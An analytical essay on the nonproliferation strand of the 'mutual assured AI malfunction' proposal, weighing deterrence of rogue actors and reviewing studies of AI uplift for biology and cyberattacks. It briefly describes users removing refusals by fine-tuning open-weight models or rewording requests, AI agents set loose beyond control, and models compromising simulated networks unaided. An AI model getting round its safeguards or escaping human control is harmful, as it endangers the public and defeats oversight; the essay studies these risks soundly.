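# Keeping Advanced AI from Rogue Actors: Nonproliferation in the Mutual Assured AI Malfunction Proposal

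## The 2025 proposal and what it means by nonproliferation

Mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, is a proposed deterrence regime for advanced AI in which a state that makes a bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed it in March 2025 as one part of a larger plan. Another part deals with rogue actors, whom the threat of sabotage may not restrain. The paper uses this term for terrorist groups and small pariah states, but not for rival great powers. It uses "nonproliferation" to mean keeping dangerous AI capabilities away from rogue actors. The word comes from arms control, where it means preventing the spread of a weapon, its ingredients or the knowledge to make it.

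Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper came out and has since become chief AI officer at Meta, as Witman reported in *A 44-minute call and a memo* (2026). The paper's backers wanted governments to act on it. Varun Krovi, director of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, called it "a call to action" and "not a theoretical exercise" in the fund's statement promoting the paper, *New proposal to prevent catastrophic escalation*. It therefore seems fair to judge the proposal as a policy, by whether its measures would work on the actors who exist.

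The plan's three parts are deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. All three respond to the prospect of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Deterrence is meant to stop great powers from racing each other to build it. Competitiveness covers how a state should stay strong in the meantime, such as by making AI chips at home in case a war over Taiwan cuts off supply, bringing AI into the armed forces and writing laws for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own).

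### Deterrence between great powers

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* gives the simplest version of the dilemma behind MAIM. A state that builds superintelligence can undermine the security of every rival if it keeps control of the system, and endangers everyone, itself included, if it loses control. Rivals therefore have a reason to step in before the project succeeds, whether by quietly corrupting a training run, disabling a datacentre with a cyberattack or, at the extreme, bombing it. A government that expects this has a reason not to start the project.

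Hendrycks and his co-authors modelled the name on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither side dares to launch a nuclear first strike because the other would retaliate. Sabotage under MAIM would stop a rival from gaining an advantage through AI, rather than punish an attack that has already happened, as nuclear retaliation does. That makes the threat easier to carry out, but rivals must notice a dangerous project in time and be able to set it back by more than a few weeks.

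Hendrycks and colleagues think that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, and that the remaining work is to keep it stable. They want states to spell out in advance which provocations would bring which responses. They also recommend building datacentres far from cities, so that an attack on one is less likely to grow into a wider war, and giving rivals some view of what goes on inside.

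Every step of this deterrence strategy needs a target. A great power's AI project is large and visible, and its owner would hate to lose it. A dozen people with a copied model and a few servers offer much less to sabotage, and they may not care about the threat. *Superintelligence Strategy* concludes that states have to deny such people the means in the first place.

### Chips, weights and who can run a model

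What there is to deny depends on how developers make an AI model. They begin with AI chips, specialised processors that perform enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Compute is the computing power that these chips supply. (In the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, the word also covers the software and infrastructure around the chips.)

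During training, the chips pass a huge body of text, images or other data through a network of connected nodes. Whenever the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections so that the network does better. Those strengths are the model's weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how to govern the release of models, defines them as the numerical parameters that determine how a model behaves. They are stored as a long list of numbers in computer files, so anyone who copies the files has a copy of the model.

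Running a model takes much less work than training it. The operator loads the finished weights onto chips, enters a question and gets an answer, without changing the weights. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but someone who already has a copy of the weights only has to pay for storage and enough chips to run the model. They can also train the copy a little further at a small fraction of the original cost, which is one way to stop it from refusing dangerous requests.

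Developers can let the public use a model in two main ways. They can keep it closed, so that users reach it only through a service that the developer or a partner runs. The company can then see requests, block some of them and shut accounts. Or they can publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes it an open-weight model. Publication benefits research and business, especially for people with few resources, but the developer cannot recall the model or see what people do with it on their own machines. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international interest because the risks cross borders and nobody can reverse the release.

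### Which threats belong to nonproliferation

Hendrycks and his co-authors match each major threat to the part of the strategy that should handle it. Four of these pairings show where deterrence ends and nonproliferation begins.

| Threat | What happens | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorism | A small group uses AI to help make a biological weapon or to attack critical infrastructure | Nonproliferation |
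| Unleashed AI agents | Someone deliberately sets an AI system loose to act beyond anyone's control | Nonproliferation |
| Superweapons | A state uses AI to develop weapons that could defeat its rivals' nuclear deterrents | Deterrence |
| Loss of control over automated AI research | AI systems take over the work of building better AI systems, and people can no longer steer the result | Deterrence |

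The proposal treats the unleashed agent and the runaway research project separately, even though an AI system escapes human control in both, because different people would have to be stopped. Automated research on the scale the proposal warns about needs a great deal of compute, and so a large project that rivals can find and threaten. One reckless person with a capable model could be enough to unleash an agent. Deterrence would do little to stop that person, but keeping the model out of reach might work.

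The rest of the table follows the same logic. Hacking ability is a matter for deterrence when a great power turns it into a strategic weapon, and for nonproliferation when a terrorist group acquires it. "Nonproliferation" therefore has a narrower meaning here than in much of the public argument about AI chips, where it can easily come to mean keeping chips from China. Hendrycks and his co-authors do discuss competition with China, but the nonproliferation part of their plan targets actors that every great power would like to see disarmed. They rely on that common interest, since Washington and Beijing need not trust each other to agree that neither gains if a terrorist has an AI with a virologist's expertise.

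### Three levers, and three ways around them

The plan has three parts. Compute security means knowing where advanced AI chips are and preventing smugglers from moving them to rogue actors. Information security protects the model weights and the sensitive research that went into them. AI security protects the finished system while people are using it. In the paper, this last term covers all measures that keep AI systems controllable, but the part relevant to nonproliferation is preventing malicious use.

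Imagine a group of a dozen people, with some money and one trained biologist, who want a model's help in making a pathogen.

A group of a dozen people could try to buy chips and build their own model, using a front company to order from a reseller. Compute security is supposed to catch this. The seller checks who the customer is, officials track shipments and stocks, and the chips may carry a feature that confirms their location. But so small a group is unlikely to have the hundreds of millions of dollars, large stores of data and skilled engineering team it would need, so a pariah state would be a more plausible buyer. The group would mainly want chips to run or retrain somebody else's model, which takes far fewer of them, and a small order is harder to notice.

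Rogue actors could instead steal a model's weights by breaking into a developer's network or bribing an employee. Information security has to prevent this, and the Center for AI Safety compares the protection it envisions to how governments guard classified intelligence. A group that succeeds avoids nearly all the cost of development, as well as the developer's monitoring. Compute security is then the only safeguard left, and it is least suited to stopping purchases as modest as the one the group would need.

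The cheapest option is to use a model that is already available to the public. If the model is closed, a member of the group opens an account and asks it questions, and the company tries to detect and refuse the dangerous ones. The Center for AI Safety compares this to how DNA synthesis companies screen orders for sequences from known pathogens. Such safeguards have become harder to beat, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, users can still sometimes get harmful answers by rewording a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

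If the model is open-weight, the group can download it. The developer may have trained it to refuse harmful requests, but the group can train it to comply, and no company monitors how the group uses it. No AI security measure reliably prevents this after release, so protection depends on the developer's earlier decision about whether to publish the weights. If a model's abilities are dangerous enough, publishing its weights gives the group the same access as stealing them would.

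These cases also show that defences reinforce one another only when an attacker has to get past all of them. If a closed model's refusals, a filter on its answers and a review of suspicious accounts each stop nine attempts in ten, and they fail independently, one attempt in a thousand gets through. (Real safeguards are unlikely to be so independent, because a phrasing that gets past the model may get past the filter too.) But buying, stealing and downloading are alternatives, and the group needs only one of them to work. Stopping 999 in 1,000 attempts to misuse a closed model does little good if the group can download an equally capable open-weight model. The three levers are therefore only about as strong as the easiest way around them.

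### Between open release and monopoly

Hendrycks and his co-authors present their strategy as medium control, between two policies they reject. Under low control, governments leave developers alone, companies sell chips to whoever can pay, and developers publish the weights of even their most capable models. Hendrycks and his co-authors reject this because rogue actors would receive the technology along with everyone else. Under high control, a single state tries to keep advanced AI to itself, for example through a secret national programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. They reject this too, because rivals would learn of the programme and sabotage it. The nonproliferation plan depends on MAIM here, because if a monopoly were safe to attempt, a great power could keep the technology from rogue actors by keeping it from everyone else.

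Medium control leaves advanced AI with several great powers and lets ordinary customers buy chips and use capable models. It shuts out rogue actors and keeps the weights of the most dangerous models private. Someone who favours open release could object that keeping weights private is more restrictive than the word "medium" suggests. Researchers and small companies with no hostile intent would lose the freedom to study and adapt the strongest models. Tracking advanced chips worldwide is also a large undertaking. The label describes who would keep access better than it describes how much work the policy would take, and almost any policy looks moderate compared with a free-for-all and a global monopoly.

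The proposal makes a more modest claim about results. It assumes each measure will sometimes fail, so it recommends several, and it describes nonproliferation as a way to gain time, "not a permanent solution". That aim is reasonable, but it changes how a measure should be judged. One that delays a terrorist group by two years may be worthwhile even if it fails in the third, provided somebody uses the two years to prepare. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly warns that once a model's weights are public, prevention alone is not enough, and people also need tools for tracing harmful models and what those models have done. Stronger critical infrastructure and institutions able to respond to unfamiliar threats, both listed in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, would help whatever route an attacker took.

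## Who counts as a rogue actor and why deterrence may not stop one

Hendrycks and colleagues define rogue actors in passing, as "terrorist groups and small pariah states". Later that month, in the podcast interview *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks used the term as shorthand for terrorists and for actors who have no sense of self-preservation or are "not particularly prudent or rational". The first definition lists types of organisation, while the second mostly describes a temperament, so an actor often fits one but not the other.

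The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo clearly counts as a rogue actor. In 1995 it released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. Hendrycks and colleagues use the attack to show what a determined group with limited expertise can do, and they warn that a similar group with AI could do far worse.

The paper's written definition of a rogue actor leaves out lone attackers because it refers to "terrorist groups". But the paper repeatedly warns about individuals, such as a single person who could unleash an AI agent. "Terrorists" would have fit this broader usage better.

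A ransomware gang, which locks a victim's files and demands payment to release them, fits neither definition. It has no political cause, and its members want to stay alive and spend the money. Yet a gang that shuts down a power grid does the same damage as a terrorist with the same tool. Hendrycks and colleagues mention "other hostile non-state actors" alongside terrorists, which might include such gangs, but they don't discuss ransomware. The line between crime and terrorism was blurry long before AI. *Deterring Terrorism* (Trager and Zagorcheva, 2005), which defends the use of deterrence against terrorists, describes the Philippine group Abu Sayyaf as a terrorist organisation that seems to care mainly about kidnapping ransoms.

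North Korea is on the paper's list of rogue actors. It is a pariah, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite its cryptocurrency thefts as a model that an unleashed AI might copy. But it doesn't match the temperament the paper describes, because the family that has ruled it since 1948 does not lack a sense of self-preservation. It is also unclear what "small" means for a country with nuclear weapons.

A bigger problem with the word "pariah" is that somebody has to decide who counts as one. Litwak's *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism* (2016) lists Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Iran as Washington's core group of "rogue states" in 2003. A network originating in Pakistan sold nuclear technology to three of those four, yet the United States named Pakistan a "major non-NATO ally" during the scandal. The label evidently depended on a country's relations with Washington as well as on its conduct. Hendrycks and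 colleagues want weaponisable AI to stay with "responsible states", but they give no test of responsibility that Beijing and Washington could both apply to a country such as Iran.

Two further cases involve people who may intend no violence. Hendrycks and colleagues want information security to stop an employee who leaks a model's weights out of a belief that everyone should have access to the technology, but leaking them doesn't make the employee a rogue actor. A Chinese company that buys smuggled chips also falls outside the definition, because China is a rival great power. Yet the example of smuggling that Hendrycks and colleagues give is a facility in Singapore that illegally reroutes its chips to China, and actual chip rules have mostly been aimed at China too. A charitable reading is that a smuggling channel that can supply China can also supply North Korea, so inspectors have to care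 about both.

The argument for nonproliferation tends not to distinguish between actors who would use AI to cause mass harm and those who might supply it to them. Aum, the lone attacker and perhaps North Korea are potential users. The leaker and the smuggler are suppliers, whether or not they intend to be. Threats that would not deter a user may work very well on a supplier.

### From intent to capability

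The paper makes the argument itself in about two sentences. Mutual sabotage restrains the *intent* of states, but rogue actors are "less predictable", so states must limit their *capabilities*. Filling in the steps from the way MAIM works gives something like this:

1. Deterrence works on intent. It leaves an opponent able to act and gives them a reason not to.
2. It therefore needs an opponent whom the deterring state can identify, and who has something to lose.
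3. Under MAIM, what the opponent stands to lose is the AI project, so rivals must be able to see the project and sabotage it.
4. Rogue actors often have no visible project, and may not care about their other losses.
5. States should therefore keep the means of mass harm out of their hands.

Unpredictability is a weak reason to expect deterrence to fail, because many unpredictable people respond to threats. The claim about visible projects is a stronger one. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a later defence of MAIM, explains that because MAIM relies on pre-emption, the prospect of sabotage can deter even if nobody could prove who was behind it. The owner's character matters much less than whether a saboteur can find the project and damage it.

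The proposal's analogy for sabotaging a rival's AI project is American pre-emption of Iran's nuclear programme, yet Iran is a state that Washington has called a rogue. If a rogue state built a datacentre large enough to train a dangerous model, its rivals could threaten it just as they would threaten a great power's, and perhaps more readily, since most rogue states have fewer ways to retaliate. A copied model on a few servers is still hard to target, so the argument that deterrence may fail depends more on how small and well hidden a project is than on whether its owner is a rogue.

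The distinction between intent and capability is also not sharp. Glenn Snyder, a Cold War theorist, distinguished deterrence by punishment, which threatens to hurt an opponent who acts, from deterrence by denial, which convinces the opponent that acting won't work. Litwak applies this distinction to nuclear terrorism and counts export controls and guarded stocks of fissile material as denial. By that definition, nonproliferation is a kind of deterrence. MAIM is also largely deterrence by denial, because sabotage works by making a project fail. Hendrycks and colleagues come close to this view when they describe identity checks on AI customers as a deterrent to malicious use.

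I don't think this refutes the argument, but its fourth step should be weaker. It should claim only that threats against rogue actors' AI projects fail when nobody can find the projects, not that all deterrence fails against rogue actors. Other threats might work, but the paper hardly discusses them.

### Why MAIM is supposed to need rational actors

Hendrycks and colleagues make a second argument that would apply even if terrorists never attacked anyone. They write that the clear warnings MAIM relies on have little value if "rogue regimes or extremist factions acquire large troves of AI chips". Preventing smuggling keeps the decisions with more responsible states. They argue that MAIM, like mutual assured destruction, requires destabilising AI to stay with rational actors.

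If a reckless regime ignored a warning and began automated AI research, the great powers would have to disable a project whose owner doesn't respond to the early, mild forms of sabotage, so they might turn to violent ones sooner. They could also mistake the regime's actions for one another's. The paper notes that AI-assisted cyberattacks may be harder to trace, and that uncertainty over who is responsible raises the risk of escalation between great powers.

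The phrase "large troves" limits this argument, though. A dozen people with a copied model can't upset the balance between Washington and Beijing in this way, although they might start a crisis by other means. The argument is about pariah states and well-funded factions, whose datacentres rivals have the best chance of finding. It supports watching for big diversions of chips but gives much less reason to worry about the small purchases that a terrorist group would make.

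It is also unclear how rational actors must be for MAIM to work. In their later essay, Hendrycks and Khoja say that criticisms based on the assumptions of mutual assured destruction, such as rationality, are mostly unhelpful, because nuclear deterrence succeeded even when those assumptions did not fully hold. This reply is reasonable, but it weakens the claim that one irrational actor with chips would make deterrence fail, since if deterrence can tolerate some irrationality from Russia, it can presumably tolerate some from North Korea.

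Keeping chips from pariahs would not guarantee that the remaining actors all accept the logic of deterrence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a critique of AI competition between states, points out that MAIM works only if the key stakeholders already believe in it. There is always "someone who doesn't get the word", and that person could easily be an official in a great power.

### Why bioweapons fall to nonproliferation

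The Lawfare podcast interview contains a better reason for treating terrorists separately, which doesn't depend on their being irrational. Hendrycks argues that biological weapons are very dangerous in the hands of rogue actors but less interesting to a superpower. He calls chemical and biological weapons "poor man's atom bombs". A superpower already has real atom bombs, which it can aim. A pathogen replicates and spreads, so it may come back to the country that released it. The main effect of widespread bioweapons for a superpower would therefore be that much weaker enemies could threaten its survival.

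Under MAIM, states would sabotage a rival's AI project if they feared that it would upset the balance of power, for instance by revealing where their nuclear submarines are. Hendrycks doubts that an AI with expert virology skills would give them the same incentive. So even if deterrence between states worked perfectly, it might not stop the development of a model that could help a terrorist build a pathogen.

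Having nuclear weapons does not reliably remove a superpower's temptation to develop biological ones. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and went on to run an enormous secret bioweapons programme. A terrorist group that fights for a homeland has a population it would rather not infect, so an uncontrollable pathogen should appeal most to people with nobody to protect, such as an apocalyptic cult or an individual who wants to kill indiscriminately. Threats are also least likely to deter these people.

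### Which terrorists respond to threats

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many American officials and scholars concluded that deterrence was useless against terrorists, and the 2002 National Security Strategy said so explicitly. Trager and Zagorcheva identify three reasons given for this view: terrorists are irrational, they are so motivated that they will die for their cause, and they have no "return address" to retaliate against. All three resemble the reasons for thinking that MAIM can't restrain a rogue actor, but Trager and Zagorcheva argue that none of the three holds in general.

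They reply to the charge of irrationality that terrorist groups usually have ranked goals and choose tactics that serve them. To be deterred, an opponent must understand the threat and give some weight to what it could gain or lose, but it need not be perfectly rational. To the objection that terrorists have no known location to retaliate against, they reply that many groups operate from known bases, and that a state can obstruct a group's political aims without finding its members, for example by arming the government the group is fighting.

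Trager and Zagorcheva take motivation more seriously, and sort groups by how much their members value political goals over life, liberty and property, and by whether the deterring state could live with some of those goals. Ordinary punishment can deter less motivated groups. If a highly motivated group has some acceptable aims, the state can threaten its political goals instead of its members. Trager and Zagorcheva concede that nothing will deter highly motivated groups whose preferences are exactly opposed to the state's, but think there are few of them. In 2005, they thought only parts of the al-Qaeda network fell into this category for the United States.

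Their best evidence comes from the southern Philippines. The Moro Islamic Liberation Front, a separatist group, had cooperated with al-Qaeda and its regional ally Jemaah Islamiah. After 2001 the American and Philippine governments threatened to put the Front on the US list of terrorist organisations, while Manila negotiated over some of the Front's demands. In November 2002 the Front promised to help arrest about 100 suspected operatives of the two networks, and it later gave the army intelligence for strikes on other militants. Force was less effective against Abu Sayyaf, another group nearby. In 2002 a joint operation with about 1,300 American troops killed several hundred of its members, but most of its leaders survived and the violence moved to another island.

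Trager and Zagorcheva admit that they can only speculate about what moved the peace talks forward, because this is one case and the talks had begun years before the threats. They are more confident that the threats changed whom the Front was willing to help. They also credited a 1996 understanding with keeping Hezbollah from attacking targets inside Israel up to the time of writing. Deterrence that lasts ten years is worth having, but it can end abruptly. In July 2006, a few months after the article came out, a Hezbollah raid across the border started a war.

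The most useful part of the article for AI is its treatment of an attack as a long process. At each stage, people give up if the expected punishment is greater than the benefit of a successful attack multiplied by the chance of success. In symbols, they stop when

*qC > pB*

where *q* is the chance of getting caught, *C* the cost of punishment, *p* the chance that the attack eventually succeeds and *B* its value to the attacker. Say that *B* is 100. Just before the attack, when *p* might be 0.9, the expected punishment has to exceed 90. At the planning stage, when *p* might be 0.1, anything over 10 will do. So Trager and Zagorcheva recommend threatening people early, even though early preparations are harder to detect.

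AI could undo some of this advantage. If a capable model raised a group's chance of success at the planning stage from 0.1 to 0.4, the threat needed to stop it would quadruple. These numbers are made up, and how much real models help is an empirical question. Denying the group the model would keep *p* low, so modest threats would still work. I think this is a better argument for nonproliferation than the one in the paper, because it requires only that AI would make rogue actors harder to deter, not that they are beyond deterrence.

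AI might also reduce the number of people whom a state can threaten. A large attack has traditionally needed financiers, logistics organizers and recruits with technical skills. Some of them are less committed than the leaders and have more to lose. Financiers in particular have assets that a government can find. *Global Counterterrorism*, another paper in this literature, likewise argues that a group's need to recruit, train, arm and fund followers gives states opportunities to make threats. If a model replaced a scientist whom the group would otherwise have had to recruit, there would be one fewer person whom the state could threaten or who might inform on the others.

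Trager and Zagorcheva think denial can help against every type of group, including the few that no punishment would deter, because hardened targets make terrorism less rewarding. But denial can also push attackers toward easier targets. Some analysts think al-Qaeda attacked the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania in 1998 partly because American sites elsewhere were better protected. Would-be attackers who can't get past one AI company's safeguards will likewise look for a model with weaker ones.

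A highly motivated group may also respond to a threat by lying low while it prepares something bigger, which Trager and Zagorcheva call "temporary deterrence". They think this can still help if the state uses the lull to go after the group. But if somebody eventually makes a suitable model available, a group that waits gets better AI without doing any work, so threats alone may only postpone the attack until it is easier.

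### Sponsors, suppliers and pariah states

Scholars are most optimistic about deterring states that might arm terrorists. Lieber and Press (2013), in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, argue that a government would hand over a bomb only if it expected to remain anonymous, and that it could not expect to. Investigators had identified the group behind 97 per cent of attacks that killed ten or more people on the territory of the United States or a major ally. The figure for high-casualty attacks worldwide was 73 per cent, according to the Belfer Center's policy brief of the paper, *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*. Tracing the group to a sponsor should then be easy, since few countries sponsor terrorism and, of those, only Pakistan had a nuclear weapon or enough material to make one.

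These rates are for conventional attacks, so applying them to a nuclear one requires some extrapolation, though the search would surely be more intense. A larger problem is that a state can lose a weapon without giving it away. In a response to the study, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2013) argued that the threat of nuclear terrorism remained. Levi's *Deterring State Sponsorship of Nuclear Terrorism* therefore considers security breaches as well as authorised transfers. Since North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, American policy has been to hold "fully accountable" any state that helps terrorists get nuclear weapons. Litwak wants Washington to make that threat explicit for a deliberate transfer by North Korea. He writes that it is highly contentious whether the threat should also cover negligent states such as Pakistan. The phrase "fully accountable" is deliberately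 vague and doesn't commit the United States to retaliate. Still, he thinks fear of punishment could push careless states to guard their stocks better.

He also sees a cost, because a state that expects punishment for a leak has less reason to cooperate with outsiders on preventing one. AI developers could face similar conflicting incentives. Hendrycks and colleagues want the law to presume developers partly responsible when malicious users of their models cause serious harm. That would give a company a good reason to improve its safeguards, but it might also give it a reason to keep quiet about a theft.

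The nuclear argument works because every route to a bomb involves a state. Litwak counts nine countries with nuclear weapons and about two dozen with weapons-grade material in civilian stocks. A terrorist looking for a capable model might get it from a company, a thief or a public download, with no government involved. The list of suspects would be much longer, and the supplier might have broken no law. But Lieber and Press's high attribution rates come mostly from intercepted calls, informants and ordinary detective work, and depend little on the physics of fissile material. Those methods could still identify the people who carried out an AI-assisted attack, even if nobody could establish which model they had used.

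The evidence on pariah states is mixed. In late October 2026, North Korean hackers stole $6.36 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, the largest such theft ever (Reddy, *FBI confirms North Korea behind record $6.36B Binance crypto heist*, 2026). Security experts believe that North Korean hackers use AI to research targets and trick people into giving them access (Constantin, *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*, 2026). The American response has included court orders and the recovery of some of the money (Geller, *US cracks down on North Korean cryptocurrency-theft scheme, recovers more Binance funds*, 2026). The regime loses little from these measures and has little reason to stop.

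Threats may still work on North Korea. Trager and Zagorcheva expect a powerful state to respond roughly in proportion to an attack, so a sponsor may get away with supporting small attacks and still fear supporting a large one. Stealing cryptocurrency has not put the North Korean regime's survival at risk, but giving terrorists a nuclear weapon would. Nobody can prove that fear has restrained the regime, since it may never have wanted to make such a transfer. Iran offers some evidence that a state with a reputation as a rogue will bargain. In 2015 it agreed to limits that would have hindered its access to weapons-grade material for 15 years. Litwak treats that agreement as a success for denial through arms control, although it took an offer as well as pressure.

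### Where the argument holds

The argument that states must limit rogue actors' capabilities because threats will not deter them applies best to apocalyptic cults and lone attackers. A lone attacker may be the clearest case, with no financier or territory to threaten and possibly no cause that a government could set back. There may be very few such people, but if one of them could start a pandemic with the right AI model, deterring everyone else would not be enough.

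The paper's description of an actor that deterrence may not stop fits most terrorist groups less well. A separatist movement with a local cause has a lot to lose from an attack that turns every major power against it. But AI could let a breakaway faction do what once required the whole organisation, and the leaders' caution wouldn't restrain that faction. Ransomware gangs fit the description even less. They want money and freedom, which governments can take away if they can reach the gang, and a government sheltering a gang may stop doing so once the damage is large enough. There are good reasons to keep dangerous tools from criminals, but they are the ordinary reasons for preventing crime.

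Whether deterrence works on North Korea depends on the act. Threats have done little to stop it from stealing. It could buy chips with stolen money, and perhaps one day it could steal a model's weights, so denial matters for theft. But its rulers have strong reasons to avoid a mass-casualty attack that others could trace to them.

An employee who leaks model weights can be found and has a job to lose, so the prospect of prison would deter most people in that position, though perhaps not a true believer. Locking down the weights still makes sense because punishment can't retrieve them, which would be true even if leakers were perfectly rational. Governments can punish a Chinese company with smuggled chips by fining it, cutting off its suppliers or banning it from their markets. The argument about rogue actors therefore doesn't apply to the company, and the case for denying it chips has to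 rest on competition with China.

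## What AI adds to a terrorist's means of attack

Keeping AI from rogue actors is worthwhile only if AI would help them. The usual term for this help is uplift, which means what an attacker can do with a model beyond what they could do with other available means, such as a search engine, a textbook or a friend with a biology degree. A model that repeats the first page of search results gives no uplift, even if its answer looks alarming.

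Arguments about uplift often confuse the knowledge a model contains, the answers it will give, and what a user can do with those answers. Researchers measure the knowledge with exams, often with the model's safeguards off. Which answers a terrorist can get depends on those safeguards, which differ between companies and which users can remove from a model whose weights are published. To measure what users can do with the answers, researchers have to compare people who have the model with similar people who don't. High exam scores don't guarantee a difference between the two groups, because a user may lack the practical skill to apply what the model provides.

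### What held Aum Shinrikyo back

Aum Shinrikyo was better equipped than Hendrycks and colleagues suggest when they present it as a group with limited expertise that AI could have made far deadlier. The cult had thousands of members, a lot of money, its own land and several trained scientists, including a chemist who led its work on nerve agents and a biologist who had studied virology. It also had years to prepare.

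Some of Aum Shinrikyo's failures came from a lack of knowledge or materials. In 1993 members sprayed anthrax from the roof of a cult-owned building in Tokyo. Apparently nobody fell ill, largely because they used a harmless vaccine strain. The cult might have learned from a good AI model why the attack failed, but it would still have had to obtain a dangerous strain.

Aum Shinrikyo's main obstacle with nerve agents was production. The cult's chemist knew how to make sarin, and in June 1994 members used it to kill eight people in Matsumoto. But Aum wanted tonnes of it, and the factory it built leaked, sickened some workers and never came close to its planned output.

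On New Year's Day 1995, a Japanese newspaper reported that police had found traces of sarin near the cult's compound, and Aum destroyed most of its stock. In March, expecting a police raid, it hurriedly made a new batch. The sarin was impure, and the five members who released it on the trains used a crude method. With better preparation, they could have killed many more people.

AI might have helped with fixing the factory and planning the release, since both take knowledge. A model that replaced a few specialists would have left fewer people who could make mistakes or attract attention. But it would not have kept the police away or given a hurried group more time.

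### Biology in exams and in the laboratory

The best-known exam is the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virology laboratories, such as why an experiment went wrong. In 2025 the leading model outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists on it, even in the experts' own specialities, as Zhang, Knight and colleagues recount in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.)

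A related exam, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, covers pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use as weapons. Experts scored 31 per cent, while all 13 models in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) scored between 48.3 and 61 per cent. These scores look low because each question lists several statements and the test-taker must pick out every true one.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments.

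Zhang and colleagues tested whether novices could use this knowledge. Many of the team worked at Scale AI, the company Wang used to run, or at the biosecurity group SecureBio. They gave eight sets of computer-based biology tasks to 57 people with little or no experience of complex experiments. Ten came from fields such as English and philosophy, and alternated between working with AI and with the internet alone. The other 47 could program, and usually did one longer task under one of the two conditions. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

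After statistical adjustment, AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, making a correct answer roughly three and a half times as likely. The headline figure of 4.16 is a ratio of odds. On both of the exams described above, novices with AI scored higher than the experts, who could use any resource except AI and help from colleagues.

| Exam | Novices with internet only | Novices with AI | Experts without AI |
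|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |

Those two rows are based on the ten participants without a science background, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. On a molecular biology exam, experts still outscored novices using AI, 32.5 per cent to 25.3 per cent. AI alone often did better than novices using it, which suggests that the novices were not getting as much help from it as they could. They were also badly overconfident. When people in the AI group said they were completely sure of an answer, they were right about 45 per cent of the time.

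AI made no clear difference on a virology design task for which participants had already been given the key scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues suspect that having the paper explains this, although the result is harder to interpret because the instructions left something out and the models refused some requests. If they are right, much of the uplift elsewhere may have come from AI helping people find the right information, which would benefit a group less if it already had a competent biologist.

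Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested the same question in a physical laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading mid-2025 models without the filters that block dangerous requests. For eight weeks they worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model how to produce a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent) did so.

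That result doesn't prove that AI was useless, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. People with AI also got further, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

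The participants' behaviour offers some clues to why AI didn't help more. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, presumably because videos show what good technique looks like. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. The models also often recommended the wrong genetic sequences or materials, errors that a novice would struggle to notice.

In mid-2025, AI gave novices a lot of knowledge but, at most, modest extra laboratory skill. The trial by Hong and colleagues was easier than a real plot in that they supplied a working laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to join the steps into one project. Even those who finished hadn't shown that they could make a virus unaided. But the trial excluded anyone with real laboratory experience, and a terrorist group might have a trained biologist, who could ask better questions and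 catch more errors.

The models have also improved. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the models Zhang and colleagues tested averaged 41 per cent, lower than any of the 13 scores in the *Beam Model Technical Report*. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate. Their result is the best evidence of what novices could do with the AI of 2025, but it gives little reassurance about the AI of late 2026.

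### Cyberattacks that a model can carry out itself

The gap between knowing how to attack and being able to do it is much smaller for cyberattacks, because a model can carry out the attack as well as describe it. AISI measures this ability with cyber ranges, simulated computer networks for a model to attack. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which represents a small, weakly defended company.

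On 1 December, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had beaten Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range, which has stronger security controls and no planted way in. The models started with a connection to the network but no login details, and gained administrative control of a fictional company's research systems without human help.

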